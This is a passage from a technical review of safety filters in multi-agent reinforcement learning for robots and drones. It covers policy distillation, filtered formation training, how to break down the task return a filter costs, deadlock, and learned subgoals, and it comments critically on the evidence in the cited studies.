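Most of the benefit came from distillation. With it, even three agents trained with soft actor-critic had no collisions. Reinforcement learning mainly helped agents reach their goals in larger teams. With 16 agents, 99.6% reached their goals under the full method and 92.6% under distillation alone, but the full method also had more collisions. Weighting distillation more heavily reduced the full method's collision rate from 7% to 1.3%.

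Across six test settings, the full method's local policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. A third of those episodes had only one agent, and the other 1,200 had three. By the usual statistical rule, zero collisions in 1,200 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.25% for three-agent teams. The policies trained with three agents also had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but with 20 agents in random layouts, 3.3% of episodes had a collision.

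Gadipudi and colleagues compared this with CBF-RL, an earlier method that also removes the filter but penalizes agents for proposing unsafe actions. With three agents and four obstacles, agents using CBF-RL's local policies collided in 5% to 44% of episodes and reached at most 11% of their goals. Every route through a crowded crossing passes close to an obstacle or another agent, so a penalty for approaching them discourages all routes. Gadipudi and colleagues tried only three penalty weights, with one training run each, so better tuning might improve the results.

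### What the bound guarantees

The distillation error limits how far the agents can intrude into their safety margin. Let h be the distance between two agents beyond their required separation, which includes a margin of 0.2 m, so that they touch only when h falls below −0.2 m. The filter lets h shrink no faster than αh, where α is 3 per second. Let ν be the amount by which the unfiltered policies exceed this rate. For agents that set their speed directly,

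h(t+1) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(t) − Δt ν(t)

With steps of Δt = 0.05 s, the factor in front of h(t) is 0.85, so the effect of an old mistake shrinks by 15% per step and mistakes don't accumulate without limit. If ν never exceeds 0.3 m/s, h never falls below −0.3/3 = −0.1 m, which is half the margin. A collision requires ν to reach at least 0.6 m/s.

The size of ν depends on how closely the policies copy the filter. Training measures the copying error only on the states used for distillation, so a guarantee for deployment needs a coverage assumption: no group of states may occur more than C times as often in deployment as in the distillation data. The probability that a given pair is in collision at a given step is then at most

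C × (average of ν²) / (α × margin)²

In one published test, ν was typically about 0.05 m/s, and C could be as high as 8 for pairs of agents. These values give a bound of 8 × 0.0025 / 0.36, or about 5.6% per pair and step. This bound guarantees nothing over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, but collisions actually occurred in 0.7% of the test's episodes.

The bound is thus more useful for explaining why better copying makes the agents safer than for certifying a team. Gadipudi and colleagues also estimated C by running the finished policies, so a designer cannot know it before deployment. It changes with a larger team or a new layout. For agents that control their acceleration, like those in the ablation tests, errors from the finite time step can use up most of the margin, and the evidence for safety comes from experiments.

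These experiments include 18 flights with three or five real drones. In 17 of them, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones touched because the policies steered them toward each other, which is the kind of mistake a safety filter is meant to correct.

### Keep the filter or remove it

The main reasons to remove the filter are communication and computing time. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, each distilled policy took 0.6 ms per step regardless of team size. The joint filter took 0.3 ms for three agents and 16.9 ms for 20, a third of the 50 ms time step. That was fast enough, but the filter also needed every agent's state and proposed action, while the distilled policies needed no messages.

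The saving would be larger for a predictive filter, since the central one that Rosetti and colleagues tested already missed its deadline with eight drones. Aliasing also occurs with predictive filters, because it affects any filter that returns the closest safe action. Near-collisions will also be scarce in the training data, as they are with any filter that works. The theory of Markgraf and colleagues covers predictive filters whose safe actions form a convex set, as they do in the corridor. Their results don't cover an open floor, where robots can pass on either side and a tiny change in the proposed action can make the executed action jump from one side to the other.

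Distillation should in principle also work with a predictive filter, since it only needs corrected actions to copy, but it would take a lot of computation. Gadipudi and colleagues' method solves the filter's problem 512 times per training step, which takes about 0.2 s at 0.4 ms per solution. At the 50 ms that Safaoui and colleagues' filter needed for six drones, the same 512 solutions would take about 26 s unless many computers shared the work. Some of the invented states would also have no safe plan, so the filter would need soft constraints to return an action for them.

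The bound doesn't apply directly to predictive filters, because it relies on a formula for h, which they normally lack. The smallest total slack in Wabersich and Zeilinger's recovery method is a control barrier function and might replace h, but the proof also uses the simple geometry of distances, so this replacement would require a new argument.

The evidence favours keeping a filter when it can run in time and its messages arrive, since none of the training methods replaces its guarantee. Distillation is still useful then, because policies that already propose nearly safe actions need fewer corrections and put the team at less risk if the filter fails.

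## A robot team trained with a filter on every robot

Dawood and colleagues trained a team of robots together, with a predictive filter on every robot, and left the filters on after training. They first posted the study in December 2023 and published a journal version in 2025. By contrast, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a single drone, and Safaoui and colleagues trained their drones without filters running.

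### Steering a formation by its centre

Three wheeled robots start at random positions in a walled arena. They must bring the centre of their formation to a target, keep set distances from each other and avoid collisions. No robot has its own target. If the target is at (2, 2), the robots have reached it when they are at (1, 1.5), (3, 1.5) and (2, 3), or at any rotation of that triangle about its centre. The robots therefore have to learn which of them takes each corner.

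Besides the laser readings and distances described earlier, each robot observes the desired spacing, the distance from the formation's centre to the target, and the action it executed in the previous step. Twenty times per second, it chooses a forward speed of up to 1 m/s and a turning speed of up to 0.75 radians per second. It cannot reverse, so unlike the standing robot in the corridor, it cannot back away from a teammate.

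Once trained, the robots exchange no messages, but they still depend on a shared source for their neighbours' positions because a laser can't distinguish a teammate from a pillar. In the study's first version, a control station collects all the robots' positions and sends each robot the distances and angles it needs. On the real robots, a motion-capture system tracked the positions.

### A critic that weighs teammates

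The learning algorithm is a multi-agent form of soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for doing the task. All the robots share one policy network. During training, the critic receives every robot's observations and actions.

The critic also has an attention module, which learns how much each teammate matters in a given situation. It encodes every robot's observation as a list of numbers. From these it computes a query qᵢ for the robot it is evaluating, and a key kⱼ and a value for each teammate j. In the standard form of attention, leaving out a scaling factor, teammate j receives the weight

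exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

If the products for two teammates are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the critic's estimate depends mostly on the first teammate. The policies don't contain this module, so it adds no computation after training.

The algorithm stores the proposed action and subtracts a penalty for deviating from the filter's action. This combination did best in the drone tests of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Because each robot observes the action it last executed, its policy also has some information about recent corrections.

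### The filter on each robot

Each robot's filter plans only that robot's path. With â for the robot's own proposed action, it minimises

R₀‖a(0) − â‖² + R Σ‖a(i)‖² + D Σ [e^(−2d₁(i)) + e^(−2d₂(i)) + e^(−2d₃(i))]

Here d₁ and d₂ are the predicted distances to two neighbours, and d₃ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The middle term discourages large actions later in the plan. The plan must follow a simple model of the robot's motion and stay within limits on its speeds, position and heading. The first version of the study gives a horizon of three seconds and weights of 0.5 for R₀, 0.1 for R and 4 for D.

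The optimization problem accounts for distance from other robots only in its objective. It has no minimum-distance constraint and no terminal set, and the objective does not change abruptly at the point where two robots touch. How close the robots may come depends on the objective's weights, which Dawood and colleagues tuned by hand.

Suppose a robot can only drive straight at a wall or slow down, and its policy keeps proposing 1 m/s. With these weights and 20 steps per second, the filter would allow 0.94 m/s at 3 m from the wall and 0.54 m/s at 2 m, and would stop the robot about 1.6 m away. A filter with a hard minimum distance of 0.5 m would not change the proposed speed until the robot was about 0.55 m from the wall, because in the model a robot can stop within one step. The real filter can also steer, so the robots don't stay that far from everything, but it still alters many harmless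 proposals.

Elnagdi (2026), the study's first author, notes in the dissertation *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that hard distance limits for several obstacles often leave the solver without a solution. The soft formulation avoids this problem because, with a penalty, standing still is always an available plan.

### Faster learning, counted in episodes

Dawood and colleagues trained the robots for 4,000 episodes in an empty arena and another 4,000 among randomly placed cylinders. They ran this training with three random seeds, both with and without the filters. The formation error, the average difference between the actual and desired distances, fell below 0.5 m in about 1,000 episodes with the filters and about 4,000 without them. The filtered teams also reached more targets per episode.

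Dawood and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the absence of collisions, which lets the robots explore more effectively. But an episode ends as soon as a robot collides or gets stuck, so filtered episodes probably lasted longer, which would also give the robots more time to reach targets. If filtered episodes ran to a limit of 400 steps and unfiltered ones ended in a crash after 100 on average, 1,000 filtered episodes would contain as much experience as 4,000 unfiltered ones. The fourfold gain is measured in episodes, and the gain per step may be much smaller. Counting episodes still makes sense for real robots, since someone has to reset the arena after each one.

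### Tests with the filter on and off

After training, Dawood and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each method with obstacles and 1,000 without, placing the robots and the target at random. MASAC and MADDPG are multi-agent learning methods without the attention module, and the team retrained both with the filter for the rows that include it. A trial that ended without success or a collision counts as a timeout:

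| Method | Obstacles | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | No | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Full method, filter switched off | No | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| MASAC | No | 58.0% | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| MASAC with filter | No | 67.7% | 0% | 32.3% |
| MADDPG | No | 9.5% | 57.7% | 32.8% |
| MADDPG with filter | No | 10.4% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Full method | Yes | 96.2% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Full method, filter switched off | Yes | 96.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
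| MASAC | Yes | 51.8% | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| MASAC with filter | Yes | 60.3% | 0% | 39.7% |
| MADDPG | Yes | 6.6% | 81.5% | 11.9% |
| MADDPG with filter | Yes | 7.6% | 0% | 92.4% |

The filter can stop a robot from hitting something, but the policy still has to find a way to the target. Whether successes or timeouts replaced the collisions therefore depended on the policy. Without obstacles, MASAC's success rate rose by slightly more than its collision rate fell. Among obstacles, its collision rate fell by 26.3 percentage points, while its success rate rose by 8.5 points and its timeout rate by 17.8 points. For MADDPG, almost every collision became a timeout.

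The learning method accounts for most of the full method's success. With the filter on and no obstacles, its success rate was about 32 percentage points higher than MASAC's, although both used the same observations and rewards. Adding the filter to MASAC raised the success rate by only about 10 points.

Dawood and colleagues also tested a decentralised predictive controller that performs the task itself. The robots never collided, but they succeeded in only 13.9% of trials without obstacles and 6.9% with them. Each robot used the target for the formation's centre as its own goal, so all three headed for the same point while trying to keep their distance. The low success rates show that this controller suits the task badly, but they are weak evidence about predictive control in general.

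Without their filters, the policies had a collision rate of 1.4% for a single target, which can become a serious problem on a longer mission. In a longer test, the robots followed eight S-shaped paths with a series of targets, starting each path from 15 different arrangements. They reached every target without a collision when the filter was on, but with it off they reached 93.7% of the targets and averaged 0.45 collisions per run, or about 54 in 120 runs.

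### Separating the filter from the penalty

The unfiltered teams in the training comparison had neither the filter nor the penalty for deviating from it, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both. Two more kinds of training would separate their effects. In one, the filter would correct actions without a penalty. In the other, the robot would execute its original proposal but still be penalized for deviating from the filter's correction.

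The filter evidently doesn't need a well-trained policy to prevent collisions in these settings. Robots running MADDPG's policies rarely reached a target, but they never collided in the filtered trials. In a video that accompanies the study, untrained policies also drive real robots with the filter protecting them.

The low collision rates with the filter off have several possible causes. The correction penalty shrank during training, which suggests that the policies' proposed actions moved closer to the executed ones, though it could also have shrunk because the robots spent less time near obstacles. The reward also encourages robots to keep the desired spacing and stay clear of obstacles, so they would learn some caution even without a correction penalty. The reward's collision penalty cannot have contributed much, since the filtered robots never collided during training.

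Other studies suggest that the correction penalty did matter. According to Gadipudi and colleagues, a filter can hide the consequences of unsafe actions, so actor-critic methods overvalue them. A correction penalty offsets some of this by lowering the reward when the filter corrects an action. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone experiments, a penalty with a large enough weight also kept the return from collapsing once the filter was off.

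Choi and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects. They trained their drone and air-taxi policies with and without a filter, and compared penalties for entering the unsafe set for a pair of agents, for triggering the filter, and for approaching a situation in which avoiding different neighbours might require conflicting actions. Policies trained with the filter did better on every measure than those trained without it, and the conflict penalty gave the best results in most cases. This supports the view that filtering can itself improve multi-agent training, though their filter checks pairs against a precomputed safe set instead of planning a path.

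Dawood and colleagues show training curves for the attention-based policy trained without a filter, but not that policy's results in the 1,000-trial tests. Running it with a filter in those tests would show whether filtered training improves the finished team or only makes training safer and quicker.

### Larger teams and fuller arenas

Each robot observes only two neighbours however large the team is, so a policy trained with three robots can run on eight. Dawood and colleagues tested it without retraining, using 100 episodes for each team size. No robots collided, so every episode that did not succeed was a timeout:

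| Number of robots | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeeded | 99% | 97% | 91% | 79% | 76% | 70% |

In a team of eight, each filter has distance terms for the robot's two neighbours but not for its other five teammates. When one of those five is the nearest object, the laser presumably detects it and the obstacle term covers it. This may explain why the robots avoided those teammates too.

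Dawood and colleagues attribute the timeouts partly to the filter's caution and partly to training the policy without moving obstacles. Extra robots act as moving obstacles and block each other's routes. Elnagdi adds that each filter treats neighbouring robots as stationary, so a robot may wait for a gap that its neighbour is about to open. The first version of the study also reports that robots often exchanged places, more noticeably in larger teams. These crossings create more chances for robots to block one another. No larger team was tested with the filters off, so the results don't show how many timeouts came from the filter and how many from the policy.

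Crowding had a similar effect on three robots. They had trained only with cylinders, but further tests added cubes and sections of wall. The success rate fell from 90.3% with four obstacles to 71.4% with eight. With moving obstacles, it fell from 81.4% with three to 71.3% with four. Every failure was again a timeout.

### Seventeen runs on real robots

For the tests on real robots, Dawood and colleagues retrained the policy with lower speeds, ten decisions per second and masses that matched the robots'. They used two Turtlebot 2 robots and one Turtlebot 4, which are small wheeled research robots, in a 5 by 5 m area. The slowest had a top speed of 0.3 m/s.

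The robots made 17 test runs: two from each of five starting arrangements, three along an S-shaped path and four with obstacles. They reached every target without a collision. Two of the starting arrangements, with the robots in a line or facing each other, had not occurred in training.

The unfiltered MASAC policies reached their targets from all five starting arrangements but nearly always collided on the way. They averaged more than seven collisions per run on the S-shaped path and hit obstacles in every obstacle test. When the robots started face to face, the filtered team took 46 s and the unfiltered team took 22 s. The filtered robots turned on the spot and left one after another, whereas the unfiltered robots drove into each other and kept moving while touching.

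This comparison changes both the learning method and the filter, so it doesn't measure what the filter alone contributed on hardware. The sample is also small. If the chance of a collision were 16% per run, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 17 runs. The runs show that a policy trained entirely in simulation can work on these slow robots, but they give little evidence about rare failures.

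### What "zero collisions" establishes

The simulations are much stronger evidence. Zero collisions in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%. Dawood and colleagues also report no collisions during filtered training. If that covers every episode with all three seeds, zero collisions in 24,000 episodes suggests a rate below about 1 in 8,000 for conditions like those in training. This result is more impressive because the policies had learned little during much of that training.

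It remains an observation about one simulator, one kind of robot and one set of weights. The first version says that the policy guarantees collision-free navigation in larger teams, but the published optimization problem does not support a guarantee. It penalizes a plan that passes too close to a teammate but does not forbid it, so the solver may choose that plan if every alternative has a higher total penalty. Without a terminal set or a hard distance limit, the shifted-plan proof cannot show that safety carries over from one step to the next.

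The filter's model also ignores braking distance by assuming that robots can stop instantly. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² from 1 m/s actually needs half a metre to stop. The penalty starts to slow robots long before they touch, which probably compensated for the error. At the 0.3 m/s of the real tests, the same robot would need less than 5 cm, so those runs barely tested the assumption. Faster or heavier robots could need more room to stop than the early braking gives them, and the filter would not detect this because it has no explicit limit to check.

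Treating neighbours as stationary adds a further error, because two robots that approach each other close the gap twice as fast as either robot's filter predicts. Sun and colleagues designed their warehouse filters to allow for every move a neighbour could make in the next step, so they can prove that the groups avoid each other for that step, provided that each filter has the neighbours' current positions or predicts them correctly.

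A provably safe version of Dawood and colleagues' filter would need a stated minimum distance, a plan that ends with the robot at rest after realistic braking, and an allowance for what its neighbours may do in the meantime. Studt and Schildbach's moving regions provide all three without messages between robots, but they require more space around each robot and more computation.

### Adjusting the weights during operation

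There appears to be no independent replication of the study. The same research group's follow-up, *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024), returns to a single robot and replaces the fixed weights with ones that a second learning agent, called the supervisor, continually adjusts. These weights set how closely the filter must follow the proposed action and how strongly it must avoid each of four nearby obstacles.

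The supervisor isn't given the robot's target. It receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the size of the correction multiplied by the distance from the nearest obstacle. The penalty for the same correction is therefore ten times as large 3 m from an obstacle as it is at 0.3 m. This favors leaving the policy's actions unchanged in open space and correcting them near obstacles.

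In three simulated arenas with pillars and L-shaped walls, robots with the adjustable filter reached more targets during training than robots with a fixed-weight filter. They had almost no collisions, while the robots with the fixed filter had none. The main score was targets reached divided by collisions, with zero collisions counted as one. The score therefore does not distinguish between no collisions and one, which matters if the purpose is to prevent every collision.

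The results suggest that fixed weights caused some of the caution in the earlier study, but they come from a single robot among stationary obstacles, so they don't cover deadlocks between teammates. For teams, Elnagdi proposes a still untested generative model that would predict several possible paths for each neighbour, so that the filter could plan around likely movements instead of waiting.

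## How much task return the filter costs

When the larger robot teams in Dawood and colleagues' experiments failed, they ran out of time without colliding. Any safe team would have had some delay, because robots sometimes have to wait for one another to avoid a collision. A less cautious filter or better-trained policies might have prevented the rest of the delay.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let J_free be the highest return a team could earn if it ignored the safety rules, J_safe the highest return it could earn without ever breaking them, and J the return it actually earns with its filter on. The total loss is

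J_free − J = (J_free − J_safe) + (J_safe − J)

Every safe team pays J_free − J_safe, the price of safety. The extra loss, J_safe − J, has two causes. Let J_filter be the highest return any policy could earn behind this particular filter. Then

J_safe − J = (J_safe − J_filter) + (J_filter − J)

J_safe − J_filter is the return lost because the filter is more restrictive than safety requires, and J_filter − J is the return lost because the policies have not learned to do as well as they could with the filter in place.

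For example, two robots at rest 17 m apart in a corridor have to hand over a parcel, which they can do once the gap is 1 m. They must never get closer than 1 m, and each can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². The return is minus the number of seconds they take.

- If a crash didn't matter, each robot would accelerate for its whole 8 m and arrive after 4 s.
- The fastest safe robots accelerate for 4 m and brake for 4 m, which takes 5.66 s.
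- A filter that assumes brakes of half the real strength makes the robots start braking after 2.67 m. The best they can then do is 6.93 s.
- Suppose the trained robots take 7.50 s.

The total loss is 3.50. Safety itself accounts for 1.66, the filter's caution for 1.27 and imperfect learning for 0.57.

Experimenters rarely know J_free or J_safe, so they usually compare a filtered team with an unfiltered one trained by the same algorithm. The unfiltered team's return may be far below J_free, and the filter can therefore appear to increase return. In experiments by Dawood and colleagues, for instance, robots trained with MASAC reached more targets with a filter than without one.

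### A filter that costs nothing

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that an ideal least-restrictive filter causes no extra loss once learning has converged. Such a filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action â and returns the action to execute. In every state of the largest safe set S\*, it meets two conditions:

- φ(s, â) is a safe action, whatever the proposal.
- φ(s, â) = â if the proposal is already safe.

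The theorem also needs these premises:

- Every episode starts in S\*.
- The dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter is a fixed function of the state and the proposal.
- The learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems of this kind, and its own conditions, such as trying actions often enough, still hold behind the filter.

The proof compares two equations. Behind the filter, the best value V(s) satisfies

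V(s) = max over all â of { r(s, φ(s, â)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and E the average over possible next states. As â runs through every possible proposal, φ(s, â) runs through exactly the safe actions. The equation is therefore the same as

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

which defines the best safe value. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so J_filter equals J_safe. A policy within ε of the best return behind the filter is also within ε of the best safe return, provided that the filter stays on.

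The proof holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one. That choice can still affect how quickly the agents learn, as action aliasing shows, but the theorem doesn't cover learning speed.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on one simulated two-wheeled car, with five training runs per method. Their filters were learned approximations, so the tests don't meet the theorem's premises exactly. The stricter filter simulated up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy and passed an action only if the car could come to rest safely. With this filter, the car never broke a rule during training. Its return matched an unfiltered soft actor-critic learner's when driving to a goal and was clearly higher when circling inside a square wall.

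In the circling task, the rewarded path lies entirely inside the wall, so staying safe probably reduces the return only a little. Unfiltered episodes also ended at the first violation, which cut off any later reward. The results therefore show that filtering doesn't necessarily hurt learning, but they don't cover a task in which the safe route yields much less reward than the unsafe one.

### Which premises a real team breaks

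A predictive filter with a small terminal set or a short horizon changes some actions that were already safe, which violates the second condition on φ.

The proof still works with a smaller set of permitted actions, as long as the filter is a fixed function. In that case, J_filter is the best return of any team restricted to those actions. The loss from caution therefore comes entirely from the safe actions that the filter rejects, and more training can't recover it.

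Some predictive filters aren't fixed functions of the state and the proposed action. A filter that falls back on a stored plan can return different actions for the same state and proposed action, depending on what it planned earlier. So can a robust filter that starts each plan from the state its previous plan predicted. The theorem could cover these filters only if the stored plan counted as part of the state and the learner observed it.

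The theorem also assumes a single learner that observes the whole state. In a team with local observations, each agent faces a non-stationary environment, so the usual convergence results don't apply. If the filters are local too, they reject some safe joint actions, as the separate limits in the corridor did.

Local observations can also make a central filter more valuable than the theorem suggests. Suppose two robots approach a blind junction and neither can observe the other. Without a filter, at least one must stop every time for the team to be safe. A central filter lets both drive on and slows one only when the other is coming. The filtered team can then get a higher return than any safe team whose agents use only their own observations.

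### What makes a filter too cautious

A short horizon lowers return even when no other robot is near. With the three-step horizon that held the corridor robots to 1 m/s, a 100 m trip takes about 100 s, compared with about 50 s for the five-step horizon.

The task return lost to a margin for model error depends on how often the team is near a limit. In the parcel example, assuming half-strength brakes lengthened the trip by 22%. On a 100 m trip with a top speed of 2 m/s, the same assumption lengthens the trip by only 1 s, from 52 s to 53 s, because the robots brake only at the end. None of the robust-filter experiments described earlier separates this loss from the others.

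Worst-case assumptions about teammates lower task return when agents pass close to each other. They made the corridor robots brake where a joint filter would have let them accelerate. Choi and colleagues calculate that an air taxi with a required separation of 2,200 feet may need up to 4,600 feet if it can't count on the other aircraft to cooperate. If all the aircraft kept 4,600 feet apart in every direction, the same airspace would hold less than a quarter as many as it would at 2,200 feet.

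### Chattering and deadlock

Chattering between the policy and the filter wastes time and energy. Oh and colleagues note that earlier studies found it in policies that didn't account for their filters. Their theorem implies that an optimal policy behind an ideal filter would avoid any chattering that lowered the return. Such chattering is then a learning problem, and is most likely when the filter is added after training. If the reward doesn't penalize abrupt changes of action, however, a policy can chatter and wear out the motors without lowering the return.

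Deadlock reduces task return more because it stops all later progress. Suppose two robots face each other at a doorway that fits one, and the filter lets either back off. If each independently backs off on 10% of steps, exactly one backs off on 18% of steps (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the average wait is between five and six steps. If both policies always push forward, the robots stay deadlocked.

Here the policies cause the deadlock, because the filter would have passed an action that ended it. Filters can also cause deadlock. If a robot's filter assumes worst-case behaviour from every neighbour, it may reject all of the robot's useful actions, in which case further training will not help.

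### Choosing a backup action with the task in mind

Zhang and colleagues' selective shield brakes fewer robots than a shield that stops the whole team, but the robots it stops still make no progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends an earlier predictive shield by changing what a single agent does when the shield intervenes.

The paper measures the loss with a quantity called recovery regret:

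RR = E[ I(s) × (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b(s))) ]

I(s) is 1 in states where the shield intervenes and 0 elsewhere. V\*(s) is the best return from state s, and Q\*(s, b(s)) is the return from taking the backup action b(s) once and acting optimally afterwards. The average E gives more weight to states the agent visits early and often. By a standard identity, RR/(1 − γ) is the total return lost through backup actions. If γ is 0.99 and the shield intervenes on 10% of steps and loses 0.5 of return each time, RR is 0.05 and the total loss is 5.

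When the learned policy proposes an action that leads to an unrecoverable state, a planner searches for actions that maximise

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

Every state in the plan must be recoverable with the ordinary backup policy. Q is the learner's estimate of the return after the plan ends, so a five-step plan can account for later rewards. The agent executes the plan's first action. If the planner finds no such plan, the agent uses the backup policy.

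The learner stores the rejected proposal with a large penalty and the executed action with its real reward, so it can learn from the planner how to get around the obstacle.

With unlimited search, the recovery regret is at most 2Bγⁿ, where B is the largest error in the learner's value estimates. With γ = 0.99 and the experiments' horizon of n = 5, γⁿ is still 0.95, so the bound is small only if the estimates are already accurate. The proof also assumes that the planner can choose the best path, but the planner is restricted to recoverable states. The bound therefore omits any return lost because the recoverable set is small.

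The hardest tests surrounded the goal with two thick rotating walls, each with an opening. The table compares ordinary and dynamic shielding after training, averaged over five runs. "Direct" robots can accelerate in any direction, and "wheeled" robots have two driven wheels:

| Task | Interventions per episode, ordinary | Interventions per episode, dynamic | Return, ordinary | Return, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
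| One gate, direct | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Moving obstacles, direct | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two thick gates, direct | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Dynamic shielding helped most where ordinary shielding intervened repeatedly. At the thick gates, the ordinary backup policy pushed the robot back outside whenever it tried to enter. This chattering hindered learning because the learner gained little experience of what lay beyond the gates. In many runs, the shield intervened more often as training went on, because the policy headed more directly for the goal.

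The method needs an exact, deterministic model, and planning took an average of 0.4 s per step whenever the shield intervened. The code was unoptimised, but the search would be much harder for a team. The planner samples only ten actions at each point in its search, which would cover little of the joint action space of five robots with two inputs each.

### Keeping agents out of conflicts

The other three methods that recover return were tested on teams, and none uses a predictive filter. Choi and colleagues combine their pairwise barrier-function filter with a conflict penalty during training.

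An agent pays the penalty only if at least two others are within the conflict range, the distance beyond which a neighbour poses no danger whatever it does. Each approaching neighbour in that range then adds

(conflict range − distance) × (distance × closing speed)

For drones with a conflict range of 1 m, two neighbours at 0.8 m and 0.6 m, each approaching at 0.5 m/s, add 0.08 and 0.12 to the penalty. With only one of these neighbours, the penalty would be zero because the filter can handle one neighbour.

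The training also introduces safety gradually. The agents learn without a filter for the first half, then with a filter whose required separation increases from near zero to the full value. This lets the agents explore before the filter restricts them, but it rules out the method for a team that learns on real hardware.

In simulated air-taxi traffic, the combination saved a lot of time. The table shows averages over 25 episodes, and "too close" is the share of recorded data in which two aircraft broke the separation rule:

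| Training | Travel time, 8 merging | Too close | Travel time, 16 crossing | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, introduced gradually | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

At the crossing, training with the filter alone made the aircraft faster but more than doubled the share of violations. Adding the penalty brought violations back down and saved more time. The penalty was less useful for small drones. In simulations with three and four drones, policies trained without it were slightly faster.

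In a flight with three real drones, the full method finished in 13 s. When the filter was added to a policy trained without it, the flight took 25 s because the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint and the drone had to approach it again. Adding a filter after training can therefore reduce task return, but a single flight is weak evidence of how often that happens.

### Telling agents when filters act

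An agent that observes only its surroundings may not know why it has stopped moving. In *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging*, Galliera, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) give their agents this information. The agents are simulated drones that must spread out, without colliding, to form a chain that keeps two moving targets in radio contact.

Each drone steers towards a series of target positions, called setpoints. Each setpoint has an ellipsoid around it that the drone can't leave while heading there. Before a drone adopts a new setpoint, its filter checks whether the new ellipsoid overlaps a neighbour's. If they overlap, the drone stays where it is. The safety proof requires neighbours to keep their setpoints fixed during the check.

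Galliera and colleagues point out that drones can block each other indefinitely under this rule. They leave it to the policies to learn a way out, and give each pair of connected drones a signal that is 1 when the filter has blocked a move because of that pair. The table shows the average over 100 test episodes, with the filter on for every team:

| Training | Communication coverage | Interventions per episode |
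|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.6% | 27.0 |
| Filter and signals | 50.1% | 20.5 |
| Same, with a penalty for each intervention | 45.0% | 15.3 |
| Same, and the episode ends at an intervention | 10.9% | 9.8 |

The number of interventions is a poor measure of lost return. The team with the fewest interventions had by far the worst coverage, probably because its drones had learned to avoid any move that might trigger the filter.

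The 12-point gain in coverage combines the effects of the signals and of training with the filter. In another comparison, drones whose signal identified the neighbour that had blocked them earned more reward than drones whose signal showed only that something had blocked them. This suggests the content of the signal matters, but there was no filtered team without a signal. Coverage also varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 12 to 17 points in the first two rows.

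### Learned subgoals above a fixed controller

A policy can also choose where each agent should go next and leave the movement to a safe controller. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a policy that gives each agent a nearby target position, or subgoal, for a fixed number of steps. A controller with no learned parts steers the agent towards it.

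For each safety limit h ≤ 0, the controller adds a variable μ ≥ 0 for the remaining margin, so that h + μ = 0. It removes any part of the motion that would break this equation. The rate at which μ can change falls to zero as μ does, so an agent can't reach the limit. The limits allow for braking distance.

The correction is a formula, so the controller doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem. Training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for a barrier-function filter that solved a quadratic program at every step.

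Guo and colleagues compared this method with the same controller steering each agent straight to its final goal. An agent succeeds if it reaches its goal without a violation. Subtracting the success rate from the share of agents that stayed safe gives those that were safe but never arrived:

| Task | Success, direct | Success, subgoals | Safe but not arrived, direct | Safe but not arrived, subgoals |
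|---|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 49.2% | 87.3% | 48.4% | 12.5% |
| LidarLine | 48.2% | 85.8% | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| LidarTarget | 71.0% | 71.9% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| LidarBicycle | 54.7% | 64.7% | 42.5% | 33.9% |
| LinearDrone | 42.9% | 93.7% | 56.7% | 6.1% |
| CrazyFlie | 94.9% | 99.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

In LidarSpread, LidarLine and LinearDrone, learned subgoals got most of the stranded agents to their goals, but in LidarTarget they made almost no difference. In the bicycle task, the safety controller lowered the share of agents that succeeded from 59.2% to 54.7%. It raised the success rate in the other five tasks, because an agent that crashes can't succeed.

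The guarantee holds for continuous time, but in the simulations up to about 1.4% of agents had a violation. Guo and colleagues attribute these violations to finite time steps, limited observations and controllers that account for only the nearest neighbours. A predictive filter could in principle replace the controller beneath the subgoals, but it would need more computation at each step.

### Constraints built into learning

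Teams can also learn to satisfy a constraint without a filter. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty to MAPPO and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. MACPO updates one agent at a time and limits how far each update may change the policy or raise the expected cost.

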